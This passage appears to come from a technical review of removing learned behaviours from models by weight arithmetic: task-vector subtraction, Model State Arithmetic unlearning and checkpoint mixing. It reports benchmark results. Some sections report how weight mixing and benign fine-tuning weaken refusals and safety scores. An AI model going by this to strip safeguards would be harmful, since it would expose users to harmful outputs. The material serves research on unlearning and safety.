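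For each task, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a shared base model on that task alone. They subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned copy's to get the task vector, then subtracted that vector from the weights of a policy that could do all ten tasks. Each of the ten edited policies attempted its target task and the other nine 20 times each, for 2,000 attempts in total.

The test was closed-loop, meaning the robot acted, saw the result and acted again until it succeeded or failed. This is harder than answering separate questions, because a slightly wrong movement changes what the camera sees next and leaves the robot in a worse position for the following movement. If an edit adds a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each of 100 steps, a robot that would otherwise always succeed finishes about 37% of its attempts.

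At strength 1, subtraction worked as intended for five of the ten skills. The robot succeeded at the targeted skill in at most 15% of attempts, and the other nine skills kept an average of 58% of their original success rate. For two more, putting the bowl on the plate and putting the wine bottle on the rack, subtraction reduced success to zero on all ten skills.

Subtraction did not fully remove the remaining three skills. The robot still put the bowl on the stove every time after the subtraction meant to prevent it, even though its other skills had dropped to 44% of their original success rate. Turning on the stove was just as hard to remove, and the robot still put the bowl on the cabinet in 30% of attempts.

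For each of the five skills they could remove, Wang and colleagues then took the smallest strength at which the robot never succeeded at the skill, and repeated the test from 20 new starting positions.

| Skill removed | Strength | Target successes | Success kept by the other nine, on average | Success rate of the worst-hit skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 0 of 20 | 78% | 35% |
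| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 1 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 1 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 1 | 0 of 20 | 48% | 0% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | 0 of 20 | 4% | 0% |

The targeted skills stayed suppressed in all 100 attempts, but each was tried only 20 times, so any one of them could plausibly still have a true success rate of up to about 16%. The other skills kept 52% on average, and every edit badly damaged at least one of them.

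The cream cheese result comes from choosing a strength high enough to remove the task completely. At strength 1, the robot still managed the task in 15% of attempts and kept 64% of its success on other tasks. Eliminating the last 15% took a strength of 1.25, which also destroyed nearly all its other skills. Ilharco and colleagues had used the opposite rule, limiting the damage first and accepting whatever remained of the target behaviour. The right rule depends on the behaviour. Limiting the damage makes sense for a verbal tic, but a developer removing something dangerous may insist on removing it completely and find that the strength required leaves no usable model.

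The developer also cannot reuse a subtraction strength that worked before. Wang and colleagues trained the drawer expert three times with the same settings, changing only the order of the data. Subtracting each resulting vector at strength 1 left success rates of 0%, 70% and 5% on the drawer skill.

The method also fails when a developer wants to remove more than one skill. When Wang and colleagues subtracted two skills together, each at a reduced strength of 0.71, the robot succeeded at the remaining skills in only 10% of attempts, and when they subtracted three, none of the remaining skills worked. Subtracting one skill and then another, both at full strength, caused the same collapse.

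Two larger policies with different designs gave similar results on the same kind of task. In OpenVLA, a model with seven billion weights, subtraction eliminated all three skills the model was initially good at, and the other skills averaged 51%. In π0.5, it eliminated all four skills tested, and the others averaged 55%.

### Why the other skills break

The obvious way to predict the damage is to compare the directions of two skills' task vectors, usually by their cosine, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Ilharco and colleagues had found that vectors for different image tasks were mostly close to right angles, with exceptions for related tasks such as reading digits and recognising traffic signs.

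In the robots, the cosine did not predict how much subtracting one skill would damage another. Wang and colleagues compared the cosine with the actual damage for 56 pairs of skills and found a correlation of −0.03. The cosine averaged about 0.01 across the ten skills, which would suggest that one could be removed without affecting the rest. The average was about the same in three other sets of tasks they tried. In one, which consists entirely of picking up objects and putting them in a basket, subtraction suppressed three of four targets, but the other skills fell to an average success rate of 6%. In a set of longer tasks with several steps, the other skills averaged 12%.

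A cosine near zero between two skills' vectors gives less protection than it seems to. It compares only the changes made by fine-tuning, but subtracting one skill's vector can damage the other skill by altering weights that it uses and that its own fine-tuning left unchanged. Suppose a weight is 2.0 in the base model. Training the drawer expert moves it to 2.6, while training the bottle expert leaves it at 2.0 because that value already suits the bottle task, so the two vectors don't overlap at this weight. In the policy that does both tasks, the weight has settled at 2.3. Subtracting the drawer vector lowers it to 1.7, a value the bottle skill has never used.

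Skills can also share a component that each expert learns separately. Suppose gripping an object requires raising another weight by 0.5. The drawer expert and the bottle expert both learn this, so both vectors contain the 0.5 increase, but the combined policy needed to learn it only once. Subtracting either vector removes the grip for both tasks. Subtracting both leaves the weight 0.5 below where it started, which may be why removing two skills is so much worse than removing one.

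Some of the robot results fit this explanation. One would expect skills to share the most in the part of the policy that produces movements, and the cosine between vectors there was about 0.26. For the drawer skill, Wang and colleagues left that part out and subtracted only from the part that handles images and language. Success on the drawer skill still fell to zero, while three other skills kept a 70% success rate, compared with 38% after the full subtraction. They treat shared behaviour as only a hypothesis, because none of their measurements predicts which skills will survive across the different sets of tasks.

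Individual cases are also hard to interpret. Removing the middle-drawer skill did the most damage to the task of opening the top drawer and putting the bowl inside. The two tasks may share a skill, but the top-drawer task may simply be easy to disrupt, since a random change to the weights had also cut its success rate from 95% to 40%. Putting the wine bottle on the rack suffered almost as much, falling from 19 successes in 20 to 8, though it has no obvious connection with drawers.

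Wang and colleagues found a measure that helps predict whether subtraction will suppress the target skill. They take a small step in the direction of the subtraction and compare how much the policy's activations change on the target task and on the others. Among the ten main skills, this gave a fairly good ranking of which ones subtraction would suppress. But it did not predict damage to other skills, and the two skills whose removal wrecked performance on every task scored as suitable targets. On another set of tasks, the only skill that subtraction could suppress had the lowest score.

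A developer therefore has to run the other skills to see how well they still work. The policy's average error on recorded demonstrations is a poor substitute for this test. In one comparison, an edit that raised this error by 0.09 removed its target and left another skill at 90%, while an edit that raised it by 0.05 reduced that skill to zero.

### Suppressed or removed

Subtraction takes less than a second once the vector exists, though training each expert took between 6 and 18 hours. At the moment of removal it needs no data, and other methods that do use data are not always better. For the middle-drawer skill, all the methods that Wang and colleagues compared brought the target to zero. The other nine skills then had these average success rates:

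| Method | Other nine skills | Data needed for the removal |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 93.3% | none |
| Retraining without the drawer task | 95.6% | all the other tasks |
| Training against the drawer task while practising the others (Gradient-Difference) | 88.3% | drawer task and other tasks |
| Subtraction | 73.9% | none |
| A similar method to Gradient-Difference (NegGrad+) | 66.1% | drawer task and other tasks |
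| Training against the drawer task alone | 0% | drawer task |

This was the skill that subtraction removed most cleanly, so the comparison probably flatters it.

The removal also seems to be shallow. Rewording the instruction did not bring the drawer skill back, but 250 steps of fine-tuning on the task raised its success rate from 0% to 85%. The base model, which had never learned the task, was still at 0% after 250 steps, though it reached 100% by 500. Wang and colleagues conclude that subtraction probably hides the skill instead of deleting it. The comparison is a little unfair, because the edited policy still had most of its other skills to build on and the base model had none. The policy retrained on the other nine tasks would have been a fairer comparison. Still, the behaviour may return quickly if a developer trains the model further on data that contains examples of it.

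### Where the date comes in

None of these experiments required knowing when the model had learned the behaviour. GPT-2 could have picked up toxic language at any point in its pretraining, and the comments used to build the vector did not have to be part of that pretraining. The vector contains whatever the fine-tuning examples teach, so it selects what to remove by content. Subtracting it can therefore remove a single robot skill from a policy trained on ten together, whereas going back to a copy from before that training would lose all ten.

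The difference between two checkpoints contains everything the model learned between them. The closest equivalent in the robot experiments is a vector for a whole set of tasks, and Wang and colleagues found that subtracting such a vector was broadly destructive.

The date a behaviour was acquired affects the task vector only through the choice of checkpoint to fine-tune in step 1. Rezaei and colleagues use a checkpoint from before the model learned the behaviour. Such a checkpoint has more to learn from the examples than the finished model and should give a clearer direction, but the resulting change may not fit the finished model's weights. Studies of removing facts from language models often include the plain task vector, built from the finished model, as a baseline, so they offer a way to test whether starting from an earlier checkpoint works better.

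## Using a checkpoint saved before the unwanted data

Subtracting the weight change made by an unwanted training stage introduces an error when other training followed that stage. The size of the error depends on how much of the unwanted change the later training had already overwritten.

### How later training overwrites earlier training

Suppose a single weight starts at 0, and each stage of training moves it halfway to the value that suits that stage's data. That value is 8 for unwanted stage A and 10 for wanted stage B.

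| Order of training | Start | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| B, then A | 0 | 5 | 6.5 |
| B alone | 0 | 5 | |

When A comes first, its recorded change is 4 and the weight ends at 7. Without A the weight would have ended at 5, so the right correction is to subtract 2. Subtracting the full 4 gives 3, which is too low because stage B had already overwritten half of A's change. When A comes second, its recorded change is 1.5, and subtracting that from the final weight of 6.5 gives 5.

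Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, used this kind of subtraction to delete personal data from image classifiers. During training, they saved the weight change from every batch (the group of examples behind one update) that contained sensitive data. When a deletion request came, they subtracted those changes. They note that undoing the second of three batches doesn't produce the model that training on only the other two would have. Accuracy stayed close to the original when they undid up to 1% of the batches but dropped quickly beyond that, although a little more training restored it.

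Language models are trained on much larger batches. According to the checkpoint list in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), the main pretraining stage of OLMo 2 7B took 928,646 updates and 3,896 billion tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens per update. Subtracting the update from a batch that contained one private letter would also remove what the model learned from the millions of other tokens in that batch. Saving every update would take about 13 petabytes of storage at two bytes per weight.

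Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, worked out where the error comes from. They write the final weights as the starting weights, plus the step that each batch would have caused from there, plus corrections that depend on the order of the batches. For the single weight above, with A first, this gives

7 = 0 + 4 + 5 − 2

The 4 and the 5 are what A and B would each have done from the start. The −2 is there because B really began at 4 and had less far to go. Thudi and colleagues' method subtracts only the step for the unwanted data, computed at the starting weights, which again gives 3. Working out the corrections as well could cost about as much as training the model. They estimate the error left behind as

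e = η²σ‖w_t − w₀‖(t − 1)/2

where η is the learning rate (the size of each step), t is the number of updates, ‖w_t − w₀‖ is how far the weights have moved in total, and σ measures how sharply the loss curves. The method therefore suits short fine-tuning runs much better than long ones.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use a formula for how much of an early example's effect survives. If the example appeared at update s and training ended after update T − 1, then approximately

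surviving effect = (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) × original effect

H is the curvature of the loss at each later update, meaning how much the training signal changes when the weights change, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. In the one-weight example η is ½ and H is 1, so each later stage halves the effect. In a real model H is a huge matrix, so later training can nearly erase the effect in some directions, leave it unchanged in others, and amplify it in others. The effect shrinks most when the later data is similar to the earlier data. For example, an early text about quantum computing has less influence on the final model if many more texts on the subject follow it.

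### Model State Arithmetic

Rezaei and colleagues don't try to recover the original change. Their method, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), learns the unwanted data again from an earlier starting point:

1. Take a checkpoint θ₀ from before the model saw the forget set.
2. Fine-tune it on the forget set to get θ₁. The difference θ₁ − θ₀ is the forget vector.
3. If there is a retain set, fine-tune θ₀ on a sample of it, usually as large as the forget set, to get θ₂. The difference θ₂ − θ₀ is the retain vector.
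4. Subtract the first vector from the final model and add the second, at strengths α and β:

θ_unlearned = θ_final − α(θ₁ − θ₀) + β(θ₂ − θ₀)

The computation needed depends on the size of the forget set, which is usually tiny compared with the rest of the training data. The retain vector probably helps by restoring what the forget set teaches besides its facts, such as a style of answering questions. When α and β are equal, θ₀ cancels out and the formula becomes θ_final + α(θ₂ − θ₁), though θ₀ has still shaped both θ₁ and θ₂.

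Ordinary negation, as used on GPT-2's toxic text, is the same except that it fine-tunes the final model instead of an earlier checkpoint. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that this gives a worse vector because the final model has already been trained on the forget set. The effects of the second exposure are then mixed with those of the first, which makes the vector a noisy and biased estimate of the data's effect.

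In the single-weight example, suppose stage B runs twice after stage A, so that the weight goes from 0 to 4, 7 and then 8.5. Without A it would have ended at 7.5, so it needs to come down by 1. Fine-tuning the final model on A's data pulls the weight from 8.5 towards 8, a change of −0.25, and subtracting that change raises the weight to 8.75. The vector points the wrong way, so a higher strength moves the weight even further from 7.5. Fine-tuning the checkpoint at 0 instead gives a change of +4, and subtracting a quarter of that from the final weight gives 7.5.

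If a model had only one weight, some strength α would always work, provided the direction was right. A real model has billions of weights, and later training has overwritten the unwanted change to a different degree in each. MSA multiplies the whole vector by the same α, so its correction can only be approximately right.

### Forgetting twenty invented authors

TOFU is a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, so a model is very unlikely to have learned about them elsewhere. Rezaei and colleagues took OLMo 2 7B at the end of its main pretraining stage, fine-tuned it on all 200 authors, and then tried to remove 20 of them. They also trained an ideal model on only the other 180.

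To score each answer, they had GPT-4o pick the closest match from the benchmark's answer, the ideal model's answer and several wrong ones, or pick none. Its choices agreed with a human's in 96% of 200 cases. Forgetting is the share of questions about the 20 removed authors for which the benchmark's answer is not the closest. Recovery is the share of these questions for which the ideal model's answer is the closest. Retention is the share of questions about the other authors for which the closest is either the benchmark's answer or the ideal model's.

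Recovery is the hardest of these scores to do well on, because the model must make the same mistakes as one that was never trained on the data. For example, one question is which author was born in Tel Aviv on 25 May 1930. The benchmark's answer is Moshe Ben-David, an invented author. The ideal model answers Yehuda Amichai, a real Israeli poet, and so does a model edited with MSA.

| OLMo 2 7B | Forgetting | Recovery | Retention |
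|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 200 authors | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Ideal model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MSA, using the checkpoint just before the authors | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary task vector | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| NPO (trains the model away from the unwanted answers) | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| RMU (disrupts the model's activations on the forget set) | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

MSA made the model forget far more than the ordinary task vector did, with equal retention. RMU did better than both on forgetting and retention, but it often makes the model refuse to answer questions about the removed authors. Rezaei and colleagues note that a refusal can reveal that someone was in the forget set. RMU looks like the better choice for a company that only wants the model to stop repeating something, while MSA is better for making the model behave as if it had never seen the data.

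At a recovery score of 0.42, most answers about the removed authors still did not match the ideal model's. The ideal model scores 0.99 only because it is compared with itself. Its answers about these authors are guesses, and a second model trained without data about the authors would probably answer some questions differently, so the best realistic score is below 0.99.

Rezaei and colleagues tried several values of the strengths α and β and kept the pair with the best combined score on a held-out part of the benchmark. That score includes recovery, which can only be calculated with the ideal model. They tuned the competing methods by the same score, so the comparison is fair. But a developer who had the ideal model would not need to unlearn anything, and a developer without it would have to choose α by some other test and might choose worse.

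On Llama 3.1 8B, MSA and the ordinary task vector scored about the same on forgetting (0.82 and 0.80), but MSA scored much higher on retention (0.91 against 0.51). On the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, with only two authors in the forget set, the methods hardly differed. MSA scored 0.65 on forgetting and 0.35 on recovery, against 0.62 and 0.40 for the task vector. Two authors make only 40 questions, so these gaps amount to one or two answers.

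When Rezaei and colleagues also ran the competing methods on earlier checkpoints of Llama 3.2 1B and applied the resulting weight changes to the final model, the methods usually performed worse. With the checkpoint from just before training on TOFU, NPO's retention fell from 0.92 to 0.71, while its forgetting barely changed. This makes sense because NPO works by making learned answers less likely, and the earlier checkpoint had not learned them yet.

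### Undoing misinformation and removing books

A second benchmark, RESTOR, tests whether unlearning can restore knowledge that bad data has overwritten. Its documents contain false information about well-known entities. Training Llama 3.1 8B on these documents lowered its accuracy on 1,051 questions about the entities from 64.80% to 44.31%. MSA raised it back to 63.95%, while the ordinary task vector raised it only to 44.50%.

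The recovery is almost complete, but this was an easy case. The last stage of training contained only the false documents, so the checkpoint just before it was the ideal model. Rolling back to that checkpoint would have recovered all the lost accuracy without any fine-tuning.

The results from older checkpoints are more informative. Even with a vector from Llama's base model, saved before instruction tuning, MSA restored the instruction-tuned model to 59.40% accuracy, recovering about 74% of the accuracy that model had lost.

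The third benchmark, MUSE-Books, more closely resembles a copyright complaint. Rezaei and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B on 29 books and then removed four of them. The score for knowledge of the remaining books was 0.62 before the removal and 0.65 after it, close to the ideal model's 0.67. The ordinary task vector lowered the score to 0.48.

They also ran membership inference attacks, which use a model's predictions to infer whether a text was in its training data. On one such attack, a score of 1 means the attack always rates the removed books as more likely to be training data than unseen text, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score was 1.00 before the removal, 0.92 after subtracting the ordinary task vector and 0.37 after MSA. The ideal model scored 0.45.

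With an older checkpoint, saved 2,207 billion tokens into pretraining, MSA lowered this score to 0.04. Rezaei and colleagues count anything below the ideal model's score as full success. But at 0.04, the removed books look much less familiar to the model than text it has never seen, so an attacker who knew this could reverse the test and identify them almost every time. The result fails the standard of retrain equivalence because the score is too low rather than too high.

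Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that some of these books may have been in the pretraining data. If so, even the older checkpoints had already been trained on them. The researchers left out one of the benchmark's usual tests, questions about the removed books' contents, because the model trained on all 29 books and the ideal model scored about the same on it. MUSE-Books therefore shows more about removing memorised wording than about removing knowledge.

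### How old the checkpoint can be

Rezaei and colleagues repeated all three OLMo tests with checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Accuracy on RESTOR was 37.6% before the removal and 49.8% in the ideal model.

| Checkpoint used | Tokens before the end of the main stage | TOFU recovery | TOFU retention | RESTOR accuracy | Knowledge of the remaining books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the main stage | 0 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 47.8% | 0.65 |
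| 3,859 billion tokens | 37 billion | 0.45 | 0.83 | 47.6% | 0.59 |
| 3,691 billion tokens | 205 billion | 0.44 | 0.85 | 47.3% | 0.63 |
| 2,207 billion tokens | 1.7 trillion | 0.40 | 0.85 | 46.2% | 0.45 |
| 500 billion tokens | 3.4 trillion | 0.31 | 0.64 | 45.7% | 0.51 |

Going back 205 billion tokens, about 5% of the run, did almost no harm. Going back 1.7 trillion seriously damaged the model's knowledge of the remaining books, though it made little difference on the other two benchmarks. The furthest one can go back without serious damage on the books therefore lies somewhere between those two checkpoints. Results on RESTOR hardly depended on the checkpoint. Rezaei and colleagues think this is because misinformation changes the weights in a very distinctive way, which even an early checkpoint captures well enough.

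Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, provide independent evidence from the same model. They wanted to reuse fine-tuning across versions of a model, so they added weight changes where MSA subtracts them. Both methods need a change learned at one checkpoint to fit another. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on mathematics and added each change to the others. The base model at the end of midtraining solved 65.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. These were its scores with the added changes:

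| Source of the added change | Score on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Main stage, 300,000 updates | 19.6% |
| Main stage, 600,000 updates | 17.3% |
| End of the main stage, 929,000 updates | 70.3% |
| Halfway through midtraining | 77.1% |
| None (fine-tuned directly) | 75.5% |

The change from 600,000 updates was about 1.4 trillion tokens old by the end of the main stage, yet adding it to the checkpoint saved at that point raised the score from 24.4% to 39.8%. The same change destroyed most of the model's ability when added after midtraining, which lasted just 12,000 updates, so age was not the only problem. Lin and colleagues conclude that changes transfer best between models that are linearly connected, meaning that performance does not collapse along the straight line between their weights.

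This matters for MSA because Rezaei and colleagues used an OLMo model from before midtraining, so their OLMo results don't show whether a vector from early pretraining would still work after a change of training stage. Their Llama results do include such a change, from the base model to the assistant, and MSA worked well there.

Adapters show a similar pattern. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) describes adapters that help a model follow longer chains of linked lines in a program. An adapter trained on a base model also worked, unchanged, in assistants built from that model, but the best layer for the adapter changed during pretraining. In the finished OLMo 3 7B, an adapter at layer 12 let the model follow 21.5 lines. At a checkpoint saved after 336 billion tokens, an adapter trained at layer 12 let it follow only 8.2 lines, while one at layer 6 let it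 follow 23.7. A vector taken from early in pretraining may therefore change layers that the finished model uses for something else.

Developers already save checkpoints far more often than MSA seems to need. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) reports that the Allen Institute saves one at least every 1,000 updates and published 267 checkpoints for OLMo 2 1B. At the batch size of the 7B model, 1,000 updates is about 4 billion tokens. Keeping one checkpoint every 200 billion tokens would mean storing about 20 for the whole main stage. These would take up about 280 gigabytes, since MSA needs only the weights.

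### Unwanted data that came early or more than once

In the tests so far, the unwanted data came at the end of training, so a checkpoint saved long before the data was also far from the final model. If the unwanted data came early in pretraining, a checkpoint saved just before it could still be trillions of tokens older than the final model.

Rezaei and colleagues tested a mild version of this. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. The web text alone raised forgetting to 0.48 because it overwrote part of what the model had learned. MSA with the checkpoint from before TOFU raised forgetting to 0.83, the same as the ideal model, and had a recovery score of 0.45. With a checkpoint from after TOFU but before the web text, forgetting was only 0.73 and recovery 0.37.

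So MSA can remove data even after the model has trained on other text. But 20 million tokens is about as much text as OLMo 2 7B processes in five updates, so this is weak evidence that MSA would work on data followed by a trillion tokens and two changes of training stage. The mathematics results from Lin and colleagues suggest that a vector that old could do more harm than good.

Repeated data makes the choice of checkpoint harder. In another experiment, the model was trained on TOFU, then the web text, then TOFU again. Checkpoints from before the first exposure gave forgetting scores of 0.75 and 0.76, and all three later ones gave 0.67. The checkpoint used for MSA should therefore come from before the first exposure. A web page copied across hundreds of sites could first appear within the first few days of pretraining, and a checkpoint from before then is probably too old to use.

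### What the developer needs to know

MSA requires the unwanted data itself, because the forget vector comes from training on it. A developer who knows only that the model has a fault cannot build the vector. An approximate date for when the model first saw the data is enough, as long as the developer has a checkpoint that certainly predates the data and is recent enough for the vector to work on the final model. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that developers keep an index of when a model encountered each piece of information.

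Exact removal needs more detailed records. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates while fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU. He then returned to a clean checkpoint and replayed the training with 400 of the 4,000 examples replaced by dummies that had no effect. All 1.5 billion parameters matched those from a separate run that had given the 400 examples zero weight. The replay didn't need the text of the deleted examples, whereas MSA has to train on it again, which may be awkward when the law requires its deletion. As with SISA, the computation needed rises steeply when the examples are scattered.

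*Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) also returns to an earlier checkpoint and trains forward on the retained data. The method has a mathematical guarantee about how closely the resulting model resembles a retrained one, but the computation it needs grows with the amount of retained data, which for a language model is nearly all the training data.

All three of MSA's benchmarks concern facts or texts that researchers added after pretraining. Each has a definite set of documents to train on, and each question has an answer that the ideal model would give. But a disposition such as flattery affects answers on every subject and may not come from any particular documents. The fine-tuning examples that mentioned goblins could serve as a forget set for ChatGPT's habit of mentioning them, but the habit began with a reward during reinforcement learning. A developer could save the model's own answers from that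 stage and fine-tune an earlier checkpoint on them, but training a model to imitate answers may change its weights differently from rewarding it for them. The older the checkpoint, the more of the vector would come from learning to write like an assistant, and subtracting that could harm the model more than the goblin habit does.

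## Mixing the weights from before and after a training stage

A developer who doesn't have the unwanted training data can still average the checkpoints from before and after the stage that introduced the unwanted behaviour, without any further training. Averaging shrinks every weight change from that stage by the same proportion, so it is worth doing only if the unwanted behaviour fades sooner than the wanted ones.

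### Why an average of two models can work

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a broken one. Suppose a network has two units, the first responding to dates and the second to names, and another network, trained from scratch, has the same units in the opposite order. In the average, both units respond half to dates and half to names, so the network can't tell them apart. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes this problem in independently trained models, whose midpoint often has a far higher loss than either model. Loss usually stays low along the straight line between two models only if they share the early part of their training or someone reorders one model's units to match the other's.

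Checkpoints from before and after a stage share their early training, and post-training moves the weights little. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared open base models with the assistants made from them. The average change was 0.6% of the size of the weights in Mistral-7B, 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and 4.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Wang also measured the loss on Wikipedia text at steps of a tenth along the straight line from each assistant to its base model, and the loss fell steadily all the way. The absence of a rise in loss along the line between two models is usually called linear mode connectivity.

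Mixing can also raise the loss sharply. In Llama-3.2-1B, where post-training had changed the weights by about 16%, the loss rose by 2.68 nats, which makes the correct next token about 15 times less probable on average. The loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats in two models made by training Qwen2.5-1.5B much further on code and mathematics. Mixing therefore looks better suited to post-training than to a long stage of further pretraining.

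Longer fine-tuning also raises the loss barrier between models, which is the highest loss on the path between them minus the average loss at its two ends. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), the barrier between pairs of fine-tuned models grew with training but stayed below 0.35 even for models that had badly overfitted, probably because LoRA adapters restrict how the weights can change.

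A low loss means that the mixed model still predicts text well, but it doesn't measure what the model has forgotten. *Fuse to Forget* (2023) found that averaging several models mostly preserves the skills they share and loses the ones they don't. For checkpoints from before and after a training stage, this suggests that abilities the model had before the stage should survive, while anything it learned during the stage, wanted or not, may be lost.

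### Reward against forgetting

Researchers first mixed weights to recover abilities that a model had lost in training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied which abilities OpenLLaMA-3B lost during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people are likely to prefer. In each round, the model generated several answers to a prompt, and the team fine-tuned it on the answers that a reward model rated highest. As the reward rose, translation from French and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

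Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF recovered some of these abilities but lost some reward. The team compared this with penalising changes to the weights, training only an adapter, making the model imitate its earlier outputs, and stopping early. All the methods traded reward against ability, but averaging gave better combinations of the two than nearly all the others. Mixing in up to four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data still did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks.

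### Recovering calibration, and what it cost

Post-training also tends to make models overconfident. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, and the calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed assistants with their base models to reduce this gap. These are their results for Gemma-3-12B, a Google model:

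| Measure | Assistant | Mix with 10% base | Mix with 50% base | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error on MMLU-Pro (lower is better) | 0.533 | 0.430 | 0.265 | 0.024 |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | 39.8% | 41.4% | 44.1% | 42.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 77.1% | 76.2% | 47.5% | 19.4% |
| Hard competition mathematics | 55.8% | 55.1% | 43.0% | 16.3% |
| ToxiGen safety score (higher is better) | 86.4 | 58.2 | 43.3 | 43.2 |

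On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the half mix is more accurate than either of the models it combines and has half the assistant's calibration error. Hu and colleagues emphasise this gain, which was larger in bigger models. But the mix loses about half of what post-training added in instruction following and a third of what it added in mathematics.

The safety score is more worrying. Replacing a tenth of the weight change undid 65% of post-training's improvement on ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark, but less than 2% of the improvement in instruction following. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same mix lowered the ToxiGen score from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the base model's 60.3. The Gemma scores may be unreliable, because the base model and every mix with at least half base weights scored 43.2 or 43.3, which may mean that the models were giving the same answer to every question.

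Hu and colleagues argue that mixing adds no new risk when the base model is already public, since anyone can use it instead. This argument doesn't help a company that serves the mixed model to its own customers.

Refusals may be more robust than the ToxiGen scores suggest. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of Llama-2-7B's chat version towards those of its base model and counted how often the resulting models complied with 80 harmful requests. The compliance rate stayed flat near the chat model. However, their automatic check looked for typical refusal phrases and sometimes counted the base model as refusing when it had only repeated its instructions.

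### Planted numbers and lost refusals

Pandey, in *Cheap Forgetting*, used mixing to remove memorised text. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA on a corpus containing 100 planted 16-digit numbers. Mixing a LoRA model with its base model amounts to scaling down the adapter. At full strength, Pandey could extract 97% of the numbers. At half strength he could extract none, and the loss on held-out text fell from 2.39 to 2.20.

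Mixing weights easily disrupts recall of long numbers because one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong. If mixing lowers the chance of getting each digit right from 99.9% to 80%, the chance of getting a 16-digit number right falls from 98% to 3%. The model may still retain a lot of information about a number it can no longer recite.

Mixing brought the held-out loss back down to 2.20, the same as the base model's. Fine-tuning had made the model worse on that text, so a full rollback to the base model would have done just as well on both measures. The test therefore doesn't show that mixing preserved anything useful from the fine-tuning.

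Fine-tuning an assistant on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) mixed the fine-tuned model with the original, safer assistant and measured both task performance and safety. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on four tasks and tested it on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 1.2% of them.

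| Fine-tuned for | Task score before | Task score after | Task score mixed | Harmful answers after | Harmful answers mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Medical advice | 0.524 | 0.571 | 0.574 | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Writing code | 71.6% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Using software tools | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.927 | 3.5% | 2.4% |

This is the best evidence for mixing as a removal method. Harmful answers fell by about 30% to 90%, while task scores held or improved. On AdvBench, a different set of harmful requests, the medical model's rate of harmful answers fell from 30.1% to 0.3%. Mixing also restored much of the model's ability to follow instructions, which fine-tuning had damaged.

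The result depends on the mixing strength, which Farn and colleagues chose by task performance without looking at safety. When they used SLERP, a method that averages weights along an arc instead of a straight line, the medical model still answered 24.3% of the HEx-PHI requests harmfully. For two models this similar, the arc and the line should almost coincide, so the difference between the two methods' results probably comes mainly from the strength selected. A developer who wants refusals back should test for them when choosing the strength. The experiments also used only harmless fine-tuning data, so they don't show whether mixing would repair a model deliberately trained to be harmful.

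### Half the weight change is not half the behaviour

A mixed model can suddenly switch from one way of answering to another as the proportions change. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, found three phases when they mixed the Instruct version of Qwen3-4B, which answers directly, with the Thinking version, which first writes out a long passage of reasoning. These are sister models, not checkpoints from before and after one training stage, but their weights are very similar and are mixed using the same arithmetic.

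| Share of Thinking weights | Answers with a reasoning passage | Score on AIME'25 mathematics | Average length in tokens | Score on following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.6% | 15,097 | 83.5% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 52.2% | 16,794 | 79.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 55.8% | 12,448 | 70.2% |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 11,189 | 68.8% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 71.0% | 12,681 | 85.9% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80.5% | 17,574 | 86.9% |
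| 1 | 99.9% | 80.4% | 22,813 | 86.6% |

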